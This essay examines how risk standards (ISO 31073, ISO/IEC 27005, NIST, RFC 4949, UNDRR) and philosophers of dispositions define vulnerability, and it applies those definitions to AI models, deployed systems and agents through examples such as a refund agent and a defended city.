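# Vulnerability in risk analysis and AI security: what it is and how exploitation leads to events

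## Risk sources, events and consequences

In risk analysis, a vulnerability is a property that makes something susceptible to a risk source, which is anything that could set off an event, usually a harmful one. Fire engineers, flood planners and computer security specialists use the idea, and people who assess artificial intelligence have borrowed it from them. In a house fire, for example, a spark from the stove might land on a timber wall that a hot summer has dried out. The wall catches fire, the house burns down, and the family who lived there lose their home. The dryness of the wood is the vulnerability, the spark is the risk source, the fire is the event, and the loss of the home is the consequence.

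The loss from a fire depends on the spark, the material it lands on and the value of the building. A spark that lands on brick goes out, and dry timber can stand for a century if no spark reaches it. If the building is an empty shed that its owner meant to pull down anyway, a fire causes hardly any loss. When an arsonist starts the fire on purpose, analysts speak of exploitation, the deliberate use of a vulnerability to bring about an event, whereas a stray spark only triggers the event.

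### The ISO vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and its risk management committee maintains a vocabulary meant for every sector. The current edition is ISO's *Risk management* (2022), numbered ISO 31073:2022. It replaced ISO's *Risk management* (2009), which practitioners call Guide 73 and which ISO withdrew in November 2023. In March 2025, ISO abandoned a proposal to revise the 2022 edition. The committee would like organizations to use these definitions to describe their risks, but it accepts that a particular discipline may need to use its own terms instead.

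India adopted the text unaltered as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). Nine of its terms, slightly reworded, are the ones a reader needs in order to follow an argument about vulnerability:

| Term | Meaning in ISO 31073 | In the timber house |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A result that someone wants to achieve | Keeping a safe roof over the family |
| Risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | The family cannot tell whether the house will still stand in autumn, and its plans depend on that |
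| Risk source | An element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination | The spark |
| Hazard | A source of potential harm | The stove that throws sparks |
| Threat | A potential source of danger, harm or another unwanted outcome | An arsonist in the district |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in a particular set of circumstances | The fire |
| Consequence | An outcome of an event that affects objectives | The family has no home |
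| Exposure | How far an organization or other interested party is subject to an event | The family sleeps in the house every night |
| Likelihood | The chance of something happening | The chance of a fire this summer |

The definition of vulnerability comes unchanged from Guide 73: "intrinsic properties of something resulting in susceptibility to a risk source that can lead ...". Other bodies word it differently, and the word "intrinsic" is disputed.

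ISO's definition of risk covers welcome outcomes as well as harmful ones, because it counts any deviation from what people expected as an effect. A winter mild enough to halve the family's use of firewood therefore falls under risk too. ISO treats uncertainty, which it describes as a lack of information, as the root of all risk. If the family knew that the house would burn down on the third of August, they would have a terrible loss to prepare for, but by this definition the fire would no longer be a risk to them.

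The terms "hazard" and "threat" overlap considerably. Engineers tend to use "hazard" for things without intentions, such as stoves and rivers, while security specialists tend to use "threat" where there is an adversary. ISO does not make this distinction. In its notes on "threat", it instead describes loss as likely and the person facing the threat as having relatively little control. "Risk source" is broader than both terms and includes them, because a risk source need not involve harm. It is the safest general term for whatever acts on a vulnerability, such as an attacker, a fault, a storm or an unusual input to a computer program.

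ISO's definition of risk source is broad because it includes elements that give rise to risk only "in combination" with others. Dry wood and a spark can together give rise to risk, so on a strict reading the wood is a risk source too, and an analyst could record it both as a source and as the location of a vulnerability. In practice, analysts avoid this double entry by first deciding what they are assessing. If they are assessing the house, they treat the wood as part of it and the spark as external, even if the spark comes from a stove in the kitchen. ISO's definition does not specify where to draw this boundary.

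Exposure and vulnerability are easy to confuse, but ISO defines them differently. Exposure is the extent to which a party, such as a family or a company, is subject to an event, while vulnerability is the susceptibility of "something", which may be an object, to a source. So a family who live in the timber house all year are more exposed to a fire there than an owner who visits for two weeks each summer, although the house and the dryness of its walls are the same in both cases. Everyday usage is looser, and people often call the house itself "exposed" because sparks keep landing on it.

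ISO deliberately defines likelihood broadly. The chance can be objective or subjective, and it can be given as a number or a description. An insurer might put the chance of a fire at 0.002 a year, and a fire officer might write "high in August". Both are statements of likelihood. ISO reserves "probability" for a measure between 0 and 1, and "frequency" for a count of events or outcomes per unit of time. It made this choice partly because many languages have no separate word for likelihood and use their word for probability in the broad sense, while the English word "probability" has narrowed to its mathematical meaning.

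Vulnerability has a small part in the vocabulary outside its own entry. Guide 73 described risk by potential events, their consequences and their likelihood, according to the extracts in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*. The 2022 note adds risk sources to that list, but not vulnerabilities. The note on risk treatment, ISO's term for modifying a risk, also leaves vulnerabilities out. Among its options are removing the risk source, changing the likelihood, changing the consequences and sharing the risk with another party, for instance through insurance. It doesn't name reducing a vulnerability, as an owner does by coating walls with fire retardant. Presumably the coating counts as a change to the likelihood, or to the consequences if it slows the fire enough for people to carry their belongings out. ISO offers the options as examples, so the omission excludes nothing, but it does suggest that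 the committee sees vulnerability as something that affects risk through likelihood and consequence, not as a separate component.

### Chains of events

A note under ISO's definition of event adds that an event can be a risk source. Suppose the fire that destroys the timber house throws burning fragments onto the roof next door. The fire is the event for the first family but a risk source for the neighbors, whose dry roof is the vulnerability and for whom the event is a second fire. The first fire also followed from an earlier event, because the spark flew when a log burst in the stove, and one cause of the bursting was that the log was wet.

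The labels therefore mark places in a chain, and the same occurrence can carry different labels depending on where the analyst starts. One person may call a fire an "event" and another may call it a "risk source" without the two disagreeing. A chain also needs something susceptible at each link. If the neighbors have a slate roof, the burning fragments that land on it go out, and the chain ends with one house lost. Anyone who traces an accident back to "the vulnerability" has usually picked one link out of several, and it is fair to ask why they picked that one.

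ISO also notes that one event may have several causes and consequences. The chain is therefore often closer to a web. An event can also be something that people expected but that did not happen. If a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire because its battery is flat, the silence is an event in ISO's sense, and in many house fires it would be the one with the worst consequences. Consequences can also grow after the first loss, through what ISO calls cascading and cumulative effects. A family might lose its house, then the papers in it, then perhaps a job that depended on living nearby.

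### Whose objectives

By definition, a consequence affects objectives, so whether an event has one depends on what people want as well as on what physically happens. The fire turns the same amount of timber into ash and gas whoever owns it, but the loss of a home is a consequence only because people wanted to live there. For the insurer, whose objective is to keep claims below premiums, the consequence is a payment. For a local builder, it is a new contract. ISO likewise notes that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another.

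A risk analyst therefore has to ask whose objectives are at stake before listing any consequences. Otherwise the list will reflect the point of view of whoever commissioned the work, and the error will rarely be obvious. That is usually an organization, since ISO wrote its vocabulary for organizations. The vocabulary also covers others with the term "interested party", which means any person or organization that a decision can affect, or that believes a decision affects it. For example, a tenant is an interested party in the landlord's choice of stove.

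The definition of vulnerability ends with the word "consequence", so it also depends on objectives. A shed that nobody wants may not be vulnerable to fire, even if its timber is as dry as that of a family's house, because burning it down would affect nobody's objectives. This seems inconsistent with the requirement that the properties be intrinsic. ISO gives no guidance on this, but one solution is to read "can lead to" broadly, so that it is enough if somebody might have had something at stake.

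### Models, deployed systems and agents

Analysts have begun to apply this vocabulary to AI. For example, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) draws on ISO 31073 to build a machine-readable set of terms for documenting AI risks under the European Union's AI Act. The first difficulty is identifying the "something" in ISO's definition. This is clear for a house, but for AI it may be a trained model, a deployed system around the model, or the kind of deployed system called an agent.

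A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current AI models get their abilities from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The model first works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months. Developers then refine it, for instance by rewarding the answers they want and penalizing the others. The result is essentially a very large collection of numbers. No single part of it holds the reason for a particular answer, as a line of ordinary software might, and according to the report, the inner workings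 of models remain poorly understood.

People seldom use a model on its own. A deployed system adds standing instructions from the operator, data the model can consult, tools, permissions and users. In the report's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. Some added parts exist for safety, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies. European law also treats models and systems separately. Golpayegani and colleagues confined their work to AI systems because the AI Act sets out a different risk-management process for general-purpose models.

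An agent is a deployed system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings by creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build agents by giving a model access to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and connecting them with code called scaffolding.

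Suppose a shop uses one model in two ways. In the first, the model answers customers' questions about refunds in a chat window, and a clerk makes the payments. A customer sends an oddly worded message, and the model wrongly replies that a refund is due. The message is the risk source and the wrong reply is the event. The clerk may well notice the mistake before paying. In the second arrangement, the model has a payment tool, and the same message leads it to send the refund itself. The wrong reply is now a step toward a further event, the payment, and the consequence is a loss of money for the shop and a small gain for the customer. The model's weights are identical in both arrangements, and only the tools and permissions around them differ. Testing the model by itself could therefore reveal the wrong reply but not how much the shop could lose.

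## How standards define a vulnerability

An analyst investigating the shop's mistaken refund could apply the term "vulnerability" to the model's tendency to misread oddly worded messages or to the payment tool that lets the agent send money without a clerk. ISO's definition is general enough to allow both. Security standards and disaster planners define the term differently, so an analyst who switches definitions will count different things as vulnerabilities.

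### ISO's wording, phrase by phrase

ISO describes a vulnerability as "intrinsic properties", without specifying whether those properties are good or bad. A vulnerability in this sense need not be a flaw, and the definition uses neither "flaw" nor "weakness". For example, sawmills dry timber on purpose because dry boards warp less, but the dryness also lets a spark set them alight. The definition doesn't mention exploitation either, so a house can be vulnerable to lightning as well as to arson. The word "intrinsic" excludes the surroundings. If arson becomes more common in the district, or the nearest fire station closes, a fire becomes more likely or more damaging, but the vulnerability doesn't change because the wood is the same. Critics doubt that analysts can separate a thing from its surroundings this cleanly.

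The phrase "of something" covers almost anything, from a roof beam or a nurse to a payroll procedure or a country. It also covers safeguards, such as a fire door with rusted hinges.

"Susceptibility to a risk source" is harder to interpret because the vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted has no entry for "susceptibility". Readers have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning, which is roughly being easily affected. The phrase does make clear that a vulnerability is always relative to a source. A slate roof resists sparks but can crack in a hailstorm, so it makes little sense to call a roof vulnerable without saying to what.

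ISO also defines a vulnerability as the properties that make something susceptible, not as the resulting susceptibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as the susceptibility itself, a "propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", according to CIPedia's *Vulnerability*, a page in an online glossary for people who protect critical infrastructure. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for calculating security losses, defines it as a probability.

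The last words, "that can lead to an event with a consequence", are ambiguous because "that" could refer to the properties, the susceptibility or the risk source. Suppose a spark leaves a faint mark on the timber house's stone doorstep, and the mark bothers nobody. The stone is slightly susceptible to sparks, and sparks can burn houses down. The doorstep therefore has a vulnerability if "that" refers to the risk source, even though the stone would play no part in a fire, but not if "that" refers to the susceptibility or the properties, because they can lead only to a faint mark.

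The risk source is the slightly more natural reading in English because it is the nearest noun. The susceptibility makes better sense, though, since an analyst wants to know what the thing itself contributes to the event. A Brazilian Portuguese version on CIPedia doesn't settle the question. A plural verb would have pointed to "properties", but the translator made "property" singular, so the verb fits all three nouns.

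The word "can" sets no minimum likelihood, so a property counts as a vulnerability no matter how rarely a suitable source appears. In ISO's vocabulary, "consequence" includes gains as well as losses. Read literally, the definition makes a field's dry soil a vulnerability to rain, because rain can lead to a better harvest. Hardly anyone uses the word this way, and ISO has a separate term, "opportunity", for circumstances that people expect to favor their objectives. The committee probably meant only harmful consequences, but it did not write that into the definition.

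### Definitions in security and disaster planning

ISO also publishes a rival definition with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical and electronic standards. Their guide to managing information security risks, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27005, 2022), defines a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or control" that someone or something can exploit "so that an event with a negative consequence occurs". A control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a lock, a rule or a backup routine. ISO and IEC revised this edition to match ISO's general risk terminology, and it credits Guide 73 for more than a dozen definitions, including those of risk owner and risk criteria. For vulnerability, however, it keeps the usual security terms "weakness" and "exploited" instead of using Guide 73's definition.

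Those words go back at least to the 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the same family of security standards. IADC's *Vulnerability*, a page in the lexicon of the International Association of Drilling Contractors, quotes that edition: "weakness of an asset or control that can be exploited by a threat". The 2014 edition changed "a threat" to "one or more threats". Neither wording includes an event or a consequence. The sixth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in July 2026. According to ISO27001security's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, it drops 65 of the previous edition's definitions and leaves only 12, so a citation of "the ISO/IEC 27000 definition" of a term is unclear unless it gives the edition.

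The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies, and many companies use it too. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a threat source could exploit, whether in an information system, its security procedures, internal controls or their implementation.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers also known as RFC 4949, defines a vulnerability as a "flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management" that someone could exploit "to violate the system's security policy". A security policy is a set of rules about who may do what with a system. This definition refers to a policy violation where ISO's refers to a consequence. An intruder who reads a confidential file and never uses the information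 has violated the policy, whether or not anyone's objectives suffer.

Disaster planners, who deal mostly with floods, storms and earthquakes, define the term differently again. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes a set of terms that the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines the word as "conditions determined by physical, social, economic and environmental factors or processes" that make individuals, communities, assets or systems more susceptible "to the impacts of hazards". Under this definition, a family too poor to repair its roof is vulnerable to storms, and so is a village where nobody can read the evacuation notice.

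### Where the definitions disagree

Four practical questions bring out the differences:

| Definition | Must there be a defect? | Must there be an attacker? | Can a missing safeguard count? | What can be vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31073 | No | No | Yes, if the lack is an intrinsic property | Anything |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | A weakness | No | Yes, as a weakness of the asset | An asset or a control |
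| NIST SP 800-30 | A weakness | No | Yes, explicitly | Information systems, procedures and controls, and also organizations |
| Shirey, RFC 4949 | A flaw or weakness | Apparently | Yes, as a weakness of design or management | A system |
| UNDRR | No | No | Yes | People, communities, assets and systems |

Something can be weak without being defective. A garden fence low enough to climb is weak against burglars, even if the builder made it exactly as the owner ordered. The *vulnerability* page in NIST's online glossary has 18 entries from different publications, some nearly identical, and they differ on this point. A note to one entry treats "weakness" as a synonym of "deficiency", which suggests that something falls short of what it should be. Another entry is narrower, requiring an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software". Two others require only "a condition that enables a threat event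 to occur".

One entry, from a glossary for US national security systems, begins with "a known weakness". A strict reading would exclude any software bug that nobody has discovered yet. It is hard to believe that the drafters intended this, since attackers particularly value the bugs that defenders have not found.

Most of the security standards do not require an attacker, although the word "exploited" suggests one. ISO/IEC 27005 covers human, environmental and technical risk sources, and states that a human source may be unintentional. NIST includes human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters among its threat sources, and refers to situations that "may accidentally exploit a vulnerability". "Trigger" would be a clearer verb for such situations, and many entries in the NIST glossary do use "exploited or triggered". Shirey comes closest to requiring an attacker. His explanation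 discusses only attacks and the people who carry them out, and he refers to violating a policy, which would be an odd way to describe the effect of a flood.

NIST is the most explicit about missing safeguards. It associates most vulnerabilities in information systems with controls that an organization has not applied, deliberately or not, or has applied but with some weakness. In a lexicon that IADC quotes, the US Department of Homeland Security takes a similar view, giving the example that installing vehicle barriers may remove a vulnerability to car bombs. Under ISO/IEC 27005, it is hard to call a missing control weak, but an analyst can describe the unprotected asset as weak instead.

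If every missing safeguard counts as a vulnerability, the list has no end. The timber house lacks both sprinklers and a moat, but no fire inspector would record the missing moat. NIST partly limits the list by noting that an organization with no database management systems is not vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, so it loses nothing by lacking a defense against it. For the threats that do apply, someone still has to judge which safeguards a sensible owner would have, and the definitions include no criteria for that judgment.

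The definitions also differ on what counts as a vulnerability. NIST starts with information systems but extends the idea to governance, such as poor communication between offices within an agency, and to outside relationships, such as dependence on a particular energy supplier. It classes a site's location in a flood-prone region separately, as a "predisposing condition", whereas the Department of Homeland Security includes location among the characteristics that can make up a vulnerability.

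In computer security, the vulnerable thing is usually separate from the people who are harmed. For example, a hospital's server has the weakness, and patients miss their operations. The UN definition counts people among the vulnerable, so the family under the leaking roof is both susceptible to the storm and harmed by it. This difference matters when the hazard is an AI system, because researchers use both meanings of "vulnerability" when they write about AI.

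### Two uses of the word for AI

Golpayegani and colleagues follow the engineering tradition. Their machine-readable set of terms, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), adapts ISO's definition to describe vulnerability as the properties of an entity, such as an AI system or one of its components, that result in susceptibility to a risk source. They omit the word "intrinsic" and ISO's closing clause about an event with a consequence. They label the definition as modified but don't explain the changes.

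Without "intrinsic", a company can record properties that depend on a system's surroundings, such as its connection to the public internet. Removing the closing clause resolves the ambiguity of "that", but also removes any requirement that something be at stake. AIRO may have dropped the clause simply because "event" is not among the eight concepts it takes from ISO 31073. AIRO defines a consequence as the direct outcome of a risk rather than of an event, a change Golpayegani and colleagues made "for better accuracy".

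The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), a companion to AIRO, supplies ready-made entries for AIRO's general concepts. Its 402 classes include 118 purposes of AI systems, 44 risk sources, 20 risk controls and 4 consequences, but the paper lists no taxonomy of vulnerabilities. A company that uses VAIR to document a system can choose a risk source from its list, but has to describe any vulnerability in its own words.

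Golpayegani and colleagues did not try to make VAIR exhaustive. They included what they needed for a set of questions about compliance with the AI Act, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean they considered vulnerabilities unimportant. ISO's broad concept of a risk source may also have contributed, because it lets an analyst classify a property of the system as a risk source, as with the dry wood.

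The other use of the word is closer to that of the disaster planners. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, each rating only those they knew about. They scored the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

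Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity. Exposure was how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity was how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the hazard occurred. For nearly all the risks, the median score was 4 or 5 for people who use AI and for "affected stakeholders", such as employees whom an AI system assesses. Companies that provide computing power and data scored only 2 for most risks. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They agreed more on extreme ratings than on middle ones, reaching consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

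The study therefore measures which people and institutions AI could harm, and its list of things that could be vulnerable did not include AI systems. But one of the 24 risks is "AI security vulnerabilities", where "vulnerabilities" means weaknesses in AI systems. For that risk, the experts were in effect rating how vulnerable banks and insurers are to weaknesses in AI. Both uses of the word are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them could take a high score for the finance sector to mean that its AI systems are badly built.

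The study also differs from ISO by including exposure, which ISO defines separately. Disaster planners have long known about this difficulty. According to a comment on the UN's 2009 definition, reproduced in CIPedia, vulnerability is independent of exposure, but people commonly use the word to cover both. PreventionWeb, UNDRR's website for disaster specialists, separates the two and describes disaster risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

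Suppose two insurance companies would each lose the same amount if an AI system failed, but the first uses AI in every department and the second uses it only to draft letters. They are equally sensitive, but under the study's definition the first company is more vulnerable because it is more exposed. An analyst who multiplied the vulnerability score by a separate exposure figure would count exposure twice.

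### Three test cases

Suppose a company has moved all its servers out of an office building, nothing worth stealing remains inside, and the last employee to leave forgot to lock the side door. By Shirey's definition, the unlocked door is a vulnerability if the company's policy forbids strangers to enter, whatever the building contains. He adds that even an easily exploited vulnerability may be tolerable when an attacker would gain little from it, so the company could record the vulnerability and leave it unfixed. NIST would also count the door as a vulnerability, because nobody applied the control of locking it. An assessor would consider the low stakes later, when rating the vulnerability's severity by the harm that exploitation could do.

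ISO 31073 and ISO/IEC 27005 include a consequence in their definitions, so an analyst who uses either has to find a possible consequence before calling the unlocked door a vulnerability. There usually is one. A trespasser could start a fire, or a child could fall down the stairs and the parents could sue the company. But if the owner plans to demolish the building tomorrow and has a guard at the gate, there may be no such consequence, in which case the door isn't a vulnerability under either standard. It would still be one under AIRO's definition, which requires only susceptibility to a risk source.

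A missing backup raises a different problem. Suppose a small clinic keeps the only copy of its patient records on one disk, and the disk wears out. The lack of a backup did not cause the failure, but it turned a routine repair into a permanent loss. Whether ISO 31073 counts this as a vulnerability depends on what the analyst takes the "something" in its definition to be. The disk's intrinsic properties are the same whether or not a copy exists elsewhere, but keeping only one copy is a property of the clinic, and it makes the clinic susceptible to disk failures.

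Whether the missing backup counts as a vulnerability also depends on the choice of event. A backup would not have stopped the disk from failing, but it would have prevented the loss of the records. The UN definition avoids this difficulty because it refers to the impacts of hazards rather than the hazards themselves, and the missing backup clearly made the impact worse. NIST includes weaknesses in backup mechanisms and gaps in contingency plans among its examples of vulnerabilities. Shirey's wording in RFC 4949 fits less well because it requires a weakness that could be exploited, and a worn-out disk doesn't exploit anything. A criminal who encrypts the only copy and demands a ransom does, so on a strict reading the missing backup would be a vulnerability because of the criminal, even if the disk is far more likely to fail on its own.

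The hardest case is a feature that works as intended but that someone can abuse. Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without asking a clerk, because small claims take up too much staff time. The agent applies the limit correctly, but a dishonest customer splits a false claim for $2,000 into 40 claims of $50, and the agent pays them all. Under ISO 31073, the refund limit is a vulnerability of the deployed system whether or not the designers made a mistake, because it is a property that makes the system susceptible to this customer, and the shop loses money as a result.

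Whether the system is vulnerable is more debatable under the definitions that require a weakness. The designers could argue that the system has no deficiency because it does exactly what the owner asked for. The owner could answer that the limit is a weak control because it applies to each payment and not to each customer. Under the narrowest entry in the NIST glossary, which requires a mistake in the software, the designers are right. Shirey's definition is more favorable to the owner because it includes vulnerabilities in design and specification as well as in implementation, and a specification can be wrong even if the programmers follow it exactly. But his definition also requires a possible violation of the security policy, and the shop may never have written a rule about splitting claims.

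The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organization that handles reports of software security problems, has a definition that deals with both objections. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which can result from design decisions as well as software defects. Any shop implicitly forbids customers to collect money it doesn't owe them, so the owner could report the refund limit as a vulnerability without proving that the software is faulty or finding a written rule that the customer broke.

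## Whether a vulnerability lies in the system or in its surroundings

ISO defines vulnerability as "intrinsic", so under its definition the timber house does not become more vulnerable to fire when the nearest fire station closes, though many people would say it does. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1990s, mostly without risk standards in mind. If vulnerability lies partly in the surroundings, an assessor who inspects only the system will miss part of it.

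### Dispositions and duplicates

Vulnerability appears to be a disposition, meaning a property that shows itself only in certain circumstances. The usual example in philosophy is a fragile glass. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) calls the shattering the "manifestation" of the glass's fragility. The circumstances of manifestation are the blow and background conditions such as temperature. A glass can be fragile without ever shattering. It is fragile because some of its molecular bonds break under strain and start a chain reaction, and this feature is the "causal basis" of the disposition. An eggshell is also fragile, but its fragility has a different causal basis.

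An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A property is extrinsic if a perfect duplicate of the thing, placed somewhere else, could lack it. Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, illustrates the distinction with mass and weight. A person's duplicate on the Moon would have the same mass but weigh less. The duplicate can also be the same thing at another time. In an example from Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, a man would stop being a brother if his brother ceased to exist, though his own body would not have changed.

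Most philosophers have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) defends this view with a story about a sorcerer who is fond of an ordinary fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass as it is but watches over it, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass would therefore survive a blow. Lewis thought it was still fragile, because it is a perfect duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, and the disposition that protects it belongs to the sorcerer.

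Lewis built this view into his definition. In slightly simplified form, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the thing kept the property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. Lewis admitted that it is also plausible to define a fragile thing simply as one that would break if struck. He found that idea less appealing, but did not claim to have proved that dispositions are intrinsic.

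### The city and its defenses

McKitrick's 1999 thesis already contained a short argument against the traditional view: if someone builds a fortress around a vulnerable object, it stops being vulnerable without undergoing any intrinsic change. Her paper *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) develops the argument with a city that an enemy could destroy from the air. A defense system shoots down every hostile aircraft, and its operators run it from outside the city limits. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

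1. Vulnerability is a disposition to come to harm when attacked.
2. If a disposition is intrinsic, perfect duplicates always share it, as long as the laws of nature stay the same.
3. The city is not vulnerable to an airstrike while the defense system is on, and it is vulnerable once the operators switch the system off.
4. Switching the system off changes nothing inside the city, so the city before and the city after are perfect duplicates.
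5. Therefore, the city's vulnerability is not intrinsic.

To support the first premise, McKitrick lists four marks of a disposition, all of which vulnerability has. A disposition has a characteristic manifestation, which for vulnerability is suffering harm. Certain circumstances, such as an attack, typically bring the manifestation about. It is typically true of a thing with the disposition that it would show the manifestation in those circumstances. Finally, people can refer to the property with an openly dispositional phrase, such as "the disposition to suffer harm when attacked".

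McKitrick claims only that some dispositions are extrinsic, so fragility can still be intrinsic, as Lewis held. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule that all dispositions are intrinsic, and she offers several besides the city. In one, taken from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, a key loses its power to open a certain door when someone changes the lock.

### Four replies

Defenders of the traditional view mostly dispute the third premise. They can argue that the city is still vulnerable when it is defended, and that people who disagree have described the property incompletely. A full description would be something like "disposed to burn if bombers attack and nobody stops them", which is true of the city whether the defense system is on or off. The surroundings help to specify the property but are not part of it. Similarly, a weightlifter on the Moon still has the strength to lift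 100 kilograms on Earth. Lewis defined poison in this way, as something disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without its antidote.

McKitrick accepts that people specify dispositions by their relations to other things, and she treats whether the dispositions are extrinsic as a separate question. She answers this reply with the duplicate test. The property with the long name passes the test for being intrinsic, but vulnerability, as most people use the word, does not. A closely related intrinsic property may well exist, but that doesn't show that people mean it when they call a city vulnerable.

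Another reply is that an underlying intrinsic disposition fully accounts for the city's vulnerability. On this view, bombs destroy the city because of what its buildings are made of, and the defense system only affects whether the bombs arrive. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong similarly argued that outside factors are part of the circumstances in which a disposition manifests itself and do not affect whether a thing has it. McKitrick answers with the example of Bill Clinton, who is recognizable. The circumstances in which someone recognizes him might include daylight and the absence of a disguise. But he would not be recognizable at all without his fame, and an exact double in a world that had never heard of Clinton would not be recognizable either.

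This answer is only partly convincing. A defender of the traditional view could count Clinton's fame as part of the circumstances and say that he is disposed to be recognized when someone who knows his face sees him. His double has that disposition too. As with the city, whether the disposition lies in the thing itself or in its surroundings depends on how much of the world one includes in the circumstances.

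A defender could also say that the system masks the vulnerability without removing it. A bottle of poison is still poisonous, and still needs its warning label, when the hospital next door has the antidote. The comparison appeals to security specialists, who have good reason not to call a weakness gone when something merely shields it. However, McKitrick's account leaves little room for masks, because she equates having a disposition with being prone to behave in a particular way, and a city that no attacker can reach is hardly prone to burn. Lewis suspected that talk of masking might be only a different style of "book-keeping". He pointed out that even people who say antidotes mask a poison's power to kill will want to add that the poison has a further disposition to kill when there is no antidote.

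The reply most familiar to engineers is that the analyst has drawn the system boundary in the wrong place. If the system is the city together with its defenses, switching off the defenses is a change inside the system, so the vulnerability of the whole is intrinsic again. Lewis similarly thought that when two things jointly produce a response, one can ascribe the disposition to either of them, to both, or to the two-part system they make up, and that in simple cases it doesn't matter which.

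Redrawing the boundary is often sensible, but it changes the question. The residents wanted to know about the city, which still goes from safe to vulnerable without changing. It is also unclear where to stop. The defenses need electricity, so the boundary should also include the power station and the government that pays for its fuel. An analyst who keeps going will eventually include the bombers, leaving no outside risk source for the system to be vulnerable to. One practical limit is to include only what the assessor has authority over. If foreigners run the defenses, the mayor can't stop them from leaving, even if the analysis counts them as part of the system.

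### Park's objection

Park rejects both McKitrick's example and her account of dispositions. Park defines an object as having a disposition if, under some condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way that changes both. For example, when a hammer hits a glass, the glass breaks and the hammer gets a tiny scratch. Park concludes, for several reasons, that the defended city is still vulnerable.

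One objection is that a disposition can exist without manifesting, so the defended city can be vulnerable even if it never suffers harm. McKitrick accepts that about dispositions, but it doesn't show that the city is vulnerable. A glass that nobody ever hits would break if somebody did hit it, whereas the defended city would escape harm even if an enemy attacked.

Park also argues that the city must already be vulnerable because it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the defense system. This inference is weak, because a bath that would be full if someone ran the tap for ten minutes may be empty now. Park could repair the argument by saying that the city would burn if someone destroyed the defenses and then bombed it, which is true of the city today. But this is the property with the long name again, and McKitrick can admit that the city has it without calling it vulnerability.

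A further objection appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more kinds of thing than an explanation needs. Park reads McKitrick as saying that extrinsic dispositions cannot cause anything, in which case they explain nothing and philosophers can do without them. But in the passage Park quotes, McKitrick says only that one explanation of how dispositions can be causes is unavailable for extrinsic ones, because it identifies a disposition with an intrinsic property. Her thesis had defended the view that dispositions can be causes. It would also be strange if the absence of a defense system made no causal difference to whether the city burned. Lewis, who agrees with Park that dispositions are intrinsic, held that absences do make such a difference.

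Park's last argument is about a universe that contains only a piece of glass. Most people would call the glass fragile, even though nothing exists that could hit it. This is a good reason to think fragility is intrinsic. McKitrick can accept that conclusion, since her view requires only that some dispositions are extrinsic. It is much less obvious that a city alone in the universe would be vulnerable to airstrikes.

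Much of the disagreement seems to come from the word "attack". For McKitrick, the attack has begun when hostile aircraft approach, and a defended city survives that. Park compares the city to the glass at the moment when "the bombs strike the city". By then the defenses have failed, and any two duplicate cities will burn alike. Both can be right because they are describing responses to different stimuli. ISO's phrase "susceptibility to a risk source" is ambiguous in the same way, because an analyst could name either the enemy air force or a falling bomb as the source. The city's susceptibility to a falling bomb is intrinsic, while its susceptibility to the air force depends on everything between them.

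### The same dispute in health care

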